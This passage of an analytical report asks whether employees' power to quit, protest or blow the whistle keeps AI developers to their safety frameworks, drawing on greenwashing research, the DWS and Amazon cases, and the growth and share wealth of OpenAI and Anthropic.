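*The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2023) analyses a randomised experiment at a Latin American bank with nearly 20,000 employees. New hires randomly assigned to spend one day of their induction on a social project were about 50% less likely than the others to leave over roughly the next ten months. Both results show that employees care about their employer's conduct, but the bank experiment also suggests that a company can satisfy them cheaply, since a day of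 volunteering costs a bank very little compared with changing whom it lends to.

Some studies find that better conduct doesn't always go with lower turnover. *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover* (2015) used tests by several thousand licensed inspectors and found that employees of fraudulent firms stayed longer. People who mind fraud may avoid such firms or leave early, so those who remain are comfortable there. Zhou (2025), in *"Sticking to One's Post" or "Backing the Right Captain"?*, found a U-shaped relationship at Chinese listed companies, where moderate ESG performance went with lower turnover but very good performance didn't.

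No comparable study of turnover at AI developers exists. The RSP seems to have helped Anthropic recruit, but nobody is known to have resigned over the removal of the pause commitment. More people probably join an AI developer because of safety than join a bank because of its climate policy, but nobody seems to have measured either group.

### Expertise and other jobs

At three points in time, Jennifer Robertson and Wren Montgomery surveyed employees who had studied environmental science or sustainability. According to Ivey Business School's *Corporate greenwashing can lead to employee retention issues* (2023), greenwashing was associated with a stronger sense that the employer was hypocritical, regardless of the employees' level of degree. But this was linked to thoughts of leaving only among those with a graduate degree in the field.

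Of the research on sustainability, this study probably applies best to AI developers, where many employees have advanced training and a professional interest in what the framework says. But it measured intentions to leave, and many people who think about leaving a job stay. Expertise in AI also doesn't extend to every risk that a framework covers. A researcher who understands a model well may be no better than a bank clerk at judging a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon.

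To leave, employees also need somewhere better to go. Leung and colleagues found that staff, especially women, were more likely to leave a company with a worse ESG reputation than other businesses in the same state. *When Does Corporate Social Responsibility Reduce Employee Turnover?* compared lawyers at large US firms before and after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Firms with more CSR lost moderately fewer lawyers to start-up law firms and other occupations, moves that people are more likely to make for more meaningful work.

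AI researchers can find other work more easily than most people, but not necessarily at a company with a better record. The employees in DesJardine and Briscoe's study often moved to cleaner companies in the same industry. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and Stelling and colleagues gave even the best of their safety frameworks a low score. A researcher who objects to a ceremonial framework may have to leave the leading developers altogether, as Benton did by joining METR. In the cost model, scarce skills raise the cost of replacing each person who leaves (R), but a shortage of better employers lowers the chance that anyone leaves (q).

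### How visible is a breach?

An auditor who doubts a company's figure for a factory's chimney emissions can often repeat the measurement, but no instrument measures whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Outsiders can try to misuse a released model but can't test one that the developer uses only internally, and they usually can't tell how hard the company's own testers tried.

Employees, like outsiders, may rely on public information to judge a company, even their own. *Greenwashing, Firm ESG Strategy, and Employee Impact*, a dissertation, reports that companies with better ESG results had more productive workers, but only where enough information about the company's behaviour was available. In one of its studies, the link appeared only after a government required companies to disclose their carbon emissions.

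Good data don't guarantee that a company will follow its policy. One of the chemicals companies that Crilly and colleagues studied still followed its policy inconsistently, because its business units had a lot of autonomy. Many sustainability promises are also vague. An asset manager's promise to "integrate" ESG factors into its investments is about as hard to check as Anthropic's clause requiring a strong argument that risk is contained.

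Sustainability promises can also have deadlines decades away. A company that pledges to reach net-zero emissions by 2040 may fall behind, but it can't strictly break the pledge until then. A safety framework applies every time a developer releases a major model, which may be several times a year, so employees get more chances to notice a gap between the framework and what the developer does.

Outsiders probably judge AI developers too favorably, for the same reason they did banks. Signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, like joining the Global Compact, was a visible act that didn't require anyone to verify what the company did next.

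### One specialist at DWS

A well-known greenwashing case of recent years began with an employee. DWS, an asset manager 80% owned by Deutsche Bank, advertised itself as a leader in ESG investing. In March 2021 it fired its sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, just before publishing its annual report, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS $19 Million Following Greenwashing Investigation*. Fixler alleged that the report misled readers about how much of the company's money was in ESG assets, and took her concerns to The Wall Street Journal.

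The US securities regulator found that DWS had failed to adequately carry out parts of its ESG policy from August 2018 until late 2021, while leading clients to believe that it would (SEC, *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations*, 2023). DWS paid $19 million over what it had told clients, without admitting or denying the findings. German investigators raided its offices, and its chief executive stepped down in June 2022 (AFP, *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'*, 2025). In April 2025 German prosecutors fined it €25 million after an investigation that The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank’s asset manager fined €25mn over greenwashing scandal* (2025) traces to Fixler's complaint.

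The DWS example weakens the case for treating AI developers as special. One specialist, without a mass resignation or a petition, exposed a sustainability policy that the company wasn't fully following, and authorities in two countries acted. The policy nearly meets the test for ceremony, because it applied to real investments, staff didn't follow parts of it, and DWS went on advertising it. It isn't clear how much following those parts would have cost DWS. The company may also have been careless rather than deliberately ignoring the policy, since the German fine was for "negligent infringement", according to ESG Dive.

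The penalties came to about $46 million, much more than the $1 million that California can fine an AI developer for one violation of SB 53. But the German fine didn't affect DWS's quarterly results, because the company had already set the money aside. The damage to its ESG claims was larger. ETF Stream's *Fixler won the battle on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says* reports that DWS cut its declared ESG assets by 75%, to €115 billion.

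A company can close the gap between its claims and its practice by claiming less, but this doesn't necessarily improve its practice. Anthropic's change to its pause commitment resembles this approach. A Greenpeace finance expert accused DWS of scaling back its sustainable finance efforts in response to the scandal.

Exposure also took a long time and hurt Fixler's career. The investment staff were supposed to apply the policy, so many of them could presumably see whether they were doing so, yet the gap lasted about three years. ETF Stream quotes Robert Eccles as saying that no financial services firm had offered Fixler a job.

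In May 2026 the SEC also denied her a whistleblower award, according to Whistleblower Network News, although she had spent two years and more than 100 hours helping its investigation. It ruled that her help wasn't "voluntary", because its officials had read the newspaper article and called her before she filed a complaint. Someone at another company who read about this might keep quiet, or at least contact the regulator before a journalist.

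DWS sold its ESG policy to clients as part of its investment products, so regulators could easily identify whom it had misled. Most customers of an AI developer don't buy its safety framework in that sense. Regulators could still pursue a developer that misled investors about its framework, and SB 53 now forbids false statements about compliance, but neither approach has a precedent as clear as the DWS case.

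### Thousands of employees at Amazon

The campaign at Amazon is closer to the collective protests at AI developers. NECN reports that Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who worked as designers at Amazon's headquarters for 15 years, became vocal critics of its climate position in 2018 and helped found Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. In 2019, more than 8,700 employees signed an open letter asking Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to act on climate change. That is more than six times the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although Amazon has a far larger workforce. That September, a day before a planned walkout over climate, Amazon pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040.

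The timing suggests that the employees had some influence. But they were asking for a stronger policy, not exposing a gap in an existing one, so the episode doesn't show that staff can make a company keep a climate pledge.

Amazon fired Cunningham and Costa in April 2020, after they had also raised concerns about how it was treating warehouse workers during the pandemic. *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* (Day, 2021) links the dismissals to those concerns. Amazon said they had broken internal policies, including one against discussing the company without approval. A year later, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, found the dismissals illegal.

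Amazon settled with the two that September (Axios, *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company*, 2021). It had to give them back pay and post a notice telling its technology and warehouse workers that it can't fire people for organising (Data Center Dynamics, *Amazon settles with workers who were illegally fired over protesting climate change*). Two people's back pay is a trivial sum for Amazon. The settlement came almost a year and a half after the dismissals, and any colleagues frightened into silence would have stayed silent for most of that time.

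The labour board's decision may not help AI staff much, because the law it enforces is mainly about working conditions. That clearly covers complaints about warehouse safety in a pandemic, but it may not cover a complaint that a model might help someone make a weapon.

People who train the most capable models are probably harder to fire than the two designers Amazon fired, because they are harder to replace. But OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in October 2026 despite the publicity it must have expected, so scarce skills don't reliably protect the people most likely to object.

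### How good the evidence is

| Factor | Where it makes ceremony costlier | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who joined because of the policy | AI developers | Inference, since nobody has measured the share |
| Staff who can judge the policy | AI developers | A survey of sustainability graduates, extended to AI by inference |
| Ease of finding other work | AI developers, but few better employers exist | Turnover studies in other industries |
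| Visibility to outsiders | Companies with measurable emissions | Crilly and colleagues on public emissions data |
| Auditors, investors and law | Companies with sustainability policies | Penalties against DWS; SB 53 is new |

Research suggests that some employees leave after their company misbehaves, and that specialists are more inclined than other employees to leave when they think the company is being hypocritical. It is reasonable to infer that AI developers employ more people like this than greenwashing companies do, and that losing them hurts AI developers more. It is much less certain that a ceremonial safety framework costs more in total than a ceremonial sustainability policy, because outsiders can penalize greenwashing companies in ways they can't yet penalize AI developers.

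Employees could still account for more of the cost at AI developers, even if the total is lower. An employee who reveals a gap may be the only source for outsiders who have almost no data, but may only confirm what an analyst has already worked out when emissions data are public. As an invented example, since nobody knows the real figures, suppose a ceremonial policy costs a chemicals company $100 million a year, of which $20 million is due to its staff, and costs an AI developer $60 million, of which $50 million is due to its staff. The cost due to staff is more than twice as high at the developer, but its total cost is still lower.

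### What real compliance costs

A company deciding whether to follow its policy also has to consider the cost of compliance. Some sustainability measures, such as using less energy, pay for themselves. In five of the 17 companies that Crilly and colleagues studied, executives saw CSR mainly as a way to find new business.

Parts of a safety framework are affordable in the same way. Testing models and blocking dangerous requests costs money, but it also helps a developer sell to cautious customers. Delaying a release or stopping development is harder to afford, since Karnofsky thought a pause at Anthropic might have had to last for years.

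So a ceremonial safety framework could be more tempting than a ceremonial sustainability policy even if it is more expensive to maintain. If a ceremonial policy costs a food company $30 million a year and compliance costs $20 million, the company will do better by complying. An AI developer whose ceremonial framework costs $300 million will still do better by keeping it than by pausing if a pause costs $2 billion. The developer might also drop the clause openly, as Anthropic did.

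Sustainability policies can contain clauses like this too. An oil company that promised to cut production would be giving up part of its main business, much as an AI developer would by pausing. The fairest comparison is between clauses that cost a similar share of a company's revenue. A developer's pause commitment should be compared with the oil company's production cut, and its routine model tests with an annual emissions report. None of the turnover studies sorts policies by the cost of following them, so they can't show whether staff have ever made a company keep one of the more expensive promises.

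## Has the constraint weakened as the companies grew?

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit. By July 2026 it had roughly 10,600, judging by the LinkedIn headcounts used in the tally of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier". This growth could weaken the constraint, because a larger workforce is less likely to agree on anything. It could also strengthen the constraint, because more people could notice a skipped test and a bigger company attracts more attention from journalists and regulators.

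### How the companies have grown

Anthropic began 2024 with about 300 employees, as Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that November. On 30 September 2026 it had around 5,300, according to share-sale filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

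Google DeepMind is harder to measure because it earns money mainly through Google's other products and because Google formed it in 2023 by merging two research groups. The petition tally implies a headcount of about 10,500, which is presumably DeepMind's, since it is far too low for all of Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 770 (November 2023); 1,700 (September 2024); 10,600 (July 2026) | 300 (start of 2024); 5,300 (September 2026) | 10,500 (July 2026) |
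| Long-term safety staff | 30 (early 2024); 16 (August 2024) | No known count | Up about 90% from the start of 2023 to August 2024 |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion (2024); about $13 billion (2025) | $1.16 billion (first half of 2025); $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | Not separate; Alphabet, Google's parent, had $350 billion (2024) |
| Staff equity | Share sales valuing the company at $86 billion (2023) and $500 billion (2025) | Awards worth $232.5 billion before costs (November 2026) | Alphabet shares, which staff can sell on the stock exchange |

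Safety staff are the hardest to count, since people disagree about who qualifies. The figures for OpenAI are Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates of how many people worked on controlling future, very powerful AI. DeepMind's team working on the same problem wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI's long-term safety researchers went from about 4% of its staff to about 1% in less than a year. Departures roughly halved the number of these researchers, and hiring in the rest of the company more than doubled the total staff, so the two contributed about equally to the decline. But these figures exclude people who work on the safety of current products. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that a large number of people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse,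 self-harm and bioweapons. They may care as much about a skipped bioweapons test as a long-term researcher would.

### New colleagues

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Even if all of the roughly 300 people who worked there at the start of 2024 had stayed, they would make up less than 6% of the staff now.

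Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five unnamed people can't show what 5,300 employees think, but Anthropic's leaders seem to share the worry. In August, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Amodei was concerned about AI workers putting money before mission, and that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question probably doesn't screen out many people, since any candidate can guess the right answer.

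When safety-minded employees become a smaller share of a company's staff, they mainly lose power to act collectively. Suppose a company starts with 300 staff, of whom 200 are safety-minded, and grows to 5,300, of whom 1,000 are. Their share has dropped from 67% to 19%, so they could no longer threaten that most of the staff would quit, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. But there are five times as many of them, and it takes only one to leak information or report to the attorney general.

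The constraint could weaken further if safety-minded people stop applying for jobs at AI companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. For years Anthropic's staff had friends and former colleagues outside the company who broadly supported it and could ask awkward questions about it. If those people now see Anthropic as a threat, some employees may take their criticism seriously, but others may stop listening.

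### Fewer people with the full picture

Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share its full internal Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. That is under 4% of its staff, and fewer people than worked there at the start of 2024. The company may share the reports with many more, but if it doesn't, hiring 5,000 people has hardly increased the number of employees who see the most sensitive evidence.

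At least one OpenAI employee had trouble seeing the evidence when the company was much smaller. In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quoted a former employee who had found details of safety procedures "very siloed". The employee couldn't work out what promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them or which staff were responsible. We don't know this person's job, and someone on the testing team might have given a different account.

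Staff turnover probably makes employees less likely to know what their company promised, which is a separate problem from not knowing what it did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that month, Adler pointed out that it had dropped a promise to run safety tests on models trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Adler had worked at OpenAI and knew the earlier text. An employee who joined a month later would have had no particular reason to compare the two versions.

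### What the shares are worth

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, outstanding staff awards covered about 2.8 billion shares. Some were options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price, and the rest were restricted stock units, which turn into shares when employees meet conditions such as length of service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the total by the $83 offer price, which works out to about $44 million per current employee.

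A typical employee has much less. Option holders first have to pay an average of $2.91 a share, taxes take a large part, and former employees may hold some of the awards. Holdings also vary widely. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. That would leave at least 2,500 people with less than $10 million.

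Because the options cost staff so little, their wealth rises and falls almost exactly with the share price. A 10% fall from $83 would take about $23 billion off the total, or $4.4 million off the average. Such a fall is plausible, since Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December.

OpenAI once used a secret contract to make criticism expensive, but owning shares can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Someone with $10 million in shares who expects a disclosure to lower the price by 5% stands to lose $500,000. Colleagues would also lose money and may resent the disclosure. The incentive to stay quiet is much weaker at Google, because bad news about one AI model would probably have less effect on the share price of a company that also owns a search engine and YouTube.

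Employees who plan to give their money away also have this incentive. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion. A safety researcher who plans to fund charities with Anthropic shares may want a high price for unselfish reasons.

Wealth also makes it easier to leave. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and will be able to sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in stock could therefore raise $1 million immediately, before tax, enough to live on for several years without a salary. Leaving is much easier for an Anthropic employee who has already sold some shares than it was for Kokotajlo, who expected when he left OpenAI in 2024 that refusing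 to sign its exit agreement would cost most of his family's wealth.

How much easier it is to quit depends on how much of their award the employee already owns. If two people each have $10 million in awards, but one owns them outright and the other will earn them over the next four years, quitting costs the first nothing and the second $10 million. An employee who sells shares while knowing about a serious undisclosed problem, then exposes it, could also be accused of insider trading.

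Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day of the listing. It is too early to answer. Many employees who want to leave may be waiting for the second chance to sell their shares, and if they do leave, it will be hard to tell whether they are protesting or retiring early.

### The price of a delay

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $190 million a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If holding back a model for a month costs a hypothetical 10% of that month's revenue, the cost has risen about 29-fold in little more than a year, from $19 million to $560 million. Few of the costs that employees can impose on a company have grown as much in that time.

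Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that pauses still has to pay for the chips it has reserved. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An employee who asked for a pause in that work would be asking the company to give up its plan.

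Anthropic can now afford a pause of some months more easily than before. It has about $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, though its commitments come to about six times its cash.

### Who left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

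The next big loss came in 2024. Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, only about 16 remained by August. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu were among those who left after Sutskever and Leike. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," said Kokotajlo, who thought people were "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of their reasons. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

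OpenAI also kept closing or rearranging its safety teams:

- In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team.
- In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework, to other research.
- In October 2024 it disbanded the team that advised on readiness for very powerful AI, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that no leading developer was ready, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for going.
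- By April 2025 Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down too, and OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams.
- In February 2026 it dissolved a seven-person team meant to keep the company true to its mission. Tech Brew reports that its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became "chief futurist".

When a company closes a team, its work may continue on other teams. Kokotajlo said some of Leike's former colleagues had moved to teams where they could do similar research, and people who work next to product engineers may catch problems earlier. But the company loses a manager whose main job was to argue for that work. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all".

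OpenAI now leaves more of the decisions to a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The company says these terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But the budget analysts Tilcsik studied gained control by staying until they held the senior jobs, and a safety researcher who leads the group for only a year has less time to build that kind of authority.

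### The people who stay

Departures change the balance of opinion among the people who remain. Suppose 10 of OpenAI's 30 long-term safety researchers would have fought hard over a broken promise. If the 14 who left were a random selection, about five of those ten would still be there. If the most critical left first, as Hirschman would expect, none of them would be. The team would be the same size either way, so its size alone isn't enough to judge how much pressure it can put on the company.

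Kokotajlo warned about groupthink among those who stayed. He argued that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it's no surprise when a company concludes that humanity would be better off if it won the race. Kokotajlo had just left in protest, so he can't be a neutral judge of his former colleagues. But his argument could hold even if everyone is honest, because a new employee who never hears colleagues defend the opposite view will find it less plausible.

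OpenAI still had critics on its staff, however, either because some had stayed or because it had hired more. Two years later, 350 of its employees signed the petition on pacing, and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had been pressing for outside scrutiny of its models.

People who leave one developer may also strengthen another. Schulman, for instance, went to Anthropic, though he left for a start-up six months later. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. It also estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after being hired, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The estimates rely on people's online profiles, cover every kind of job, and predate Anthropic's share sale. They suggest that OpenAI had more trouble keeping people than the other two,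 but not that safety was the reason. High retention is also ambiguous, since people may stay because they trust the company or because it owes them a lot of stock.

### Bengio's call

On 8 October 2026, Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, asking the safety-minded among them to leave the leading developers. He began by admitting that for years he had mistakenly told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

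Bengio then argues that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The companies' leaders warn about the danger but act as if they have no choice. Each American company says it must beat China, and also the other companies, because only it will behave morally. Bengio rejects these arguments and doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, so he wants researchers to work somewhere that isn't in the race, such as LawZero, his own non-profit. He is open about his interest in recruiting them.

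Scott Alexander made the fullest case that autumn for staying. He argued that careful companies need strong safety teams if no global pause comes. The two men disagree mostly about whether those teams can affect what their companies do. If they can't, a company loses little when a safety researcher leaves, and the researcher is free to do something more useful. If they can, the researcher's replacement may do the job less well. Benton reports that many safety researchers share this worry, and that many at Anthropic are terrified of what they're building.

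How people leave matters a lot to whether a framework is ceremonial. Bengio asks each reader to reflect and decide. If they leave one by one, the result may look like OpenAI in 2024, when the company lost half of its long-term safety staff and the departures did not visibly change its plans. Researchers who agreed to resign together if their company broke a particular clause would keep their influence until then, and the company would know what would trigger the resignations. They would have to trust each other, though, and the clause would have to be clear enough for them to agree that the company had broken it. There is no public count of how many people have left because of Bengio's letter.

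### What a larger company adds

Some of the new pressure on AI developers comes from their size. California requires a developer to follow its own safety framework only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Anthropic was too small in 2023 for such a rule to apply. Because it has grown, it now has a legal duty to keep promises that used to be voluntary, and employees who report the company have legal protection.

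Going public adds to this, because investors could sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate if Anthropic misled investors about how it follows its framework. The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, though Desiree Fixler's experience after the DWS case suggests that whistleblowers can't count on an award. An employee who found a serious gap at Anthropic in 2023 would have had to persuade a journalist that a start-up's voluntary policy mattered, but now shareholders would want to know about it.

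Public attention has grown as well. In 2023 few people outside the field had heard of safety frameworks. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking to the UN Security Council about the loss of control over AI agents. An accusation backed by documents would probably do more damage now, but it would also compete for attention with general warnings about extinction.

### Is size the cause?

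If growth weakened the constraint, smaller developers should keep their safety promises better than larger ones. The evidence for that is poor.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed in Seoul. Eight were missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks. The eight included IBM and Samsung, both very large companies, but also Mistral, MiniMax and 01.AI, which are much smaller than OpenAI. Magic, a small start-up that builds AI for programming, did publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to the framework from Anthropic, a far bigger company than Magic.

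xAI, Elon Musk's company, is another awkward case for the idea that small developers are more careful. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took until August. Its staff was a small fraction of Google's. A year after the draft, half of its founders had left, according to Tech Brew, although those who went in February 2026 said friendly goodbyes and didn't accuse it of neglecting safety.

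The timing at OpenAI doesn't fit well with the idea that growth weakened the constraint either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when it was tiny compared with today. OpenAI had perhaps a tenth of its present staff when it used secret exit agreements and reportedly withheld most of the computing power it had promised the Superalignment team. If those were failures of the constraint, they happened before most of the company's growth.

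Competition explains some of this better than growth does. In spring 2025, Google still hadn't published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model was already widely considered the most capable available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the report on it. The two companies differed greatly in size but were competing with each other. Anthropic also cited rivals and the lack of regulation when it dropped its pause commitment, and a company with 300 employees would have faced the same rivals.

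This evidence does not fully rule out growth as a cause. Small developers with weak frameworks may never have had many safety-minded employees, so they may have had no constraint to lose. The fairest test would compare developers that began with many such employees and grew at different speeds, but only Anthropic clearly began with many, so the comparison can't be made. Size is also linked to the other causes, since Anthropic grew partly because it competed hard, and its higher revenue makes the next delay more expensive.

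### Power and willingness

Employees can fail to constrain a company because they lack the power to hurt it, in which case they object and the company carries on regardless. They can also fail because they aren't willing to hurt it, and then nobody objects. But silence could also mean that nobody saw a gap or that there wasn't one.

OpenAI looks more like the first case. Its staff complained about computing power and rushed tests, but later reports suggest the company changed little. It then closed teams whose leaders might have objected again.

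At Anthropic the problem looks more like unwillingness to object. Staff had a year to oppose the removal of the pause commitment, and most of those who commented publicly agreed with removing it. Their growing wealth may have made it easier to agree, but several gave reasons that someone without that wealth could hold just as sincerely. Staff haven't become quieter about the danger, but the colleagues Coxon described had become fatalistic about the race.

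This kind of fatalism makes people less willing to act because they think they are powerless. One person may not be able to stop an industry, but it takes much less to make one company run a test it has promised to run. A researcher who has given up on stopping the industry may not notice that this is still possible.

Anthropic's employees have also gained a little formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes only on "certain limited matters". The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders need the employees to do this, employees could protect the trust by refusing. They could also help overrule it if it stood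 in the way of the company's plans, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board.

Safety-minded employees' informal power may not last. It depends on the company's need for people who can build its models, and Anthropic plans to have AI do more of that work. If the plan succeeds, threats to resign will have less influence on the company, however many safety-minded people it employs.
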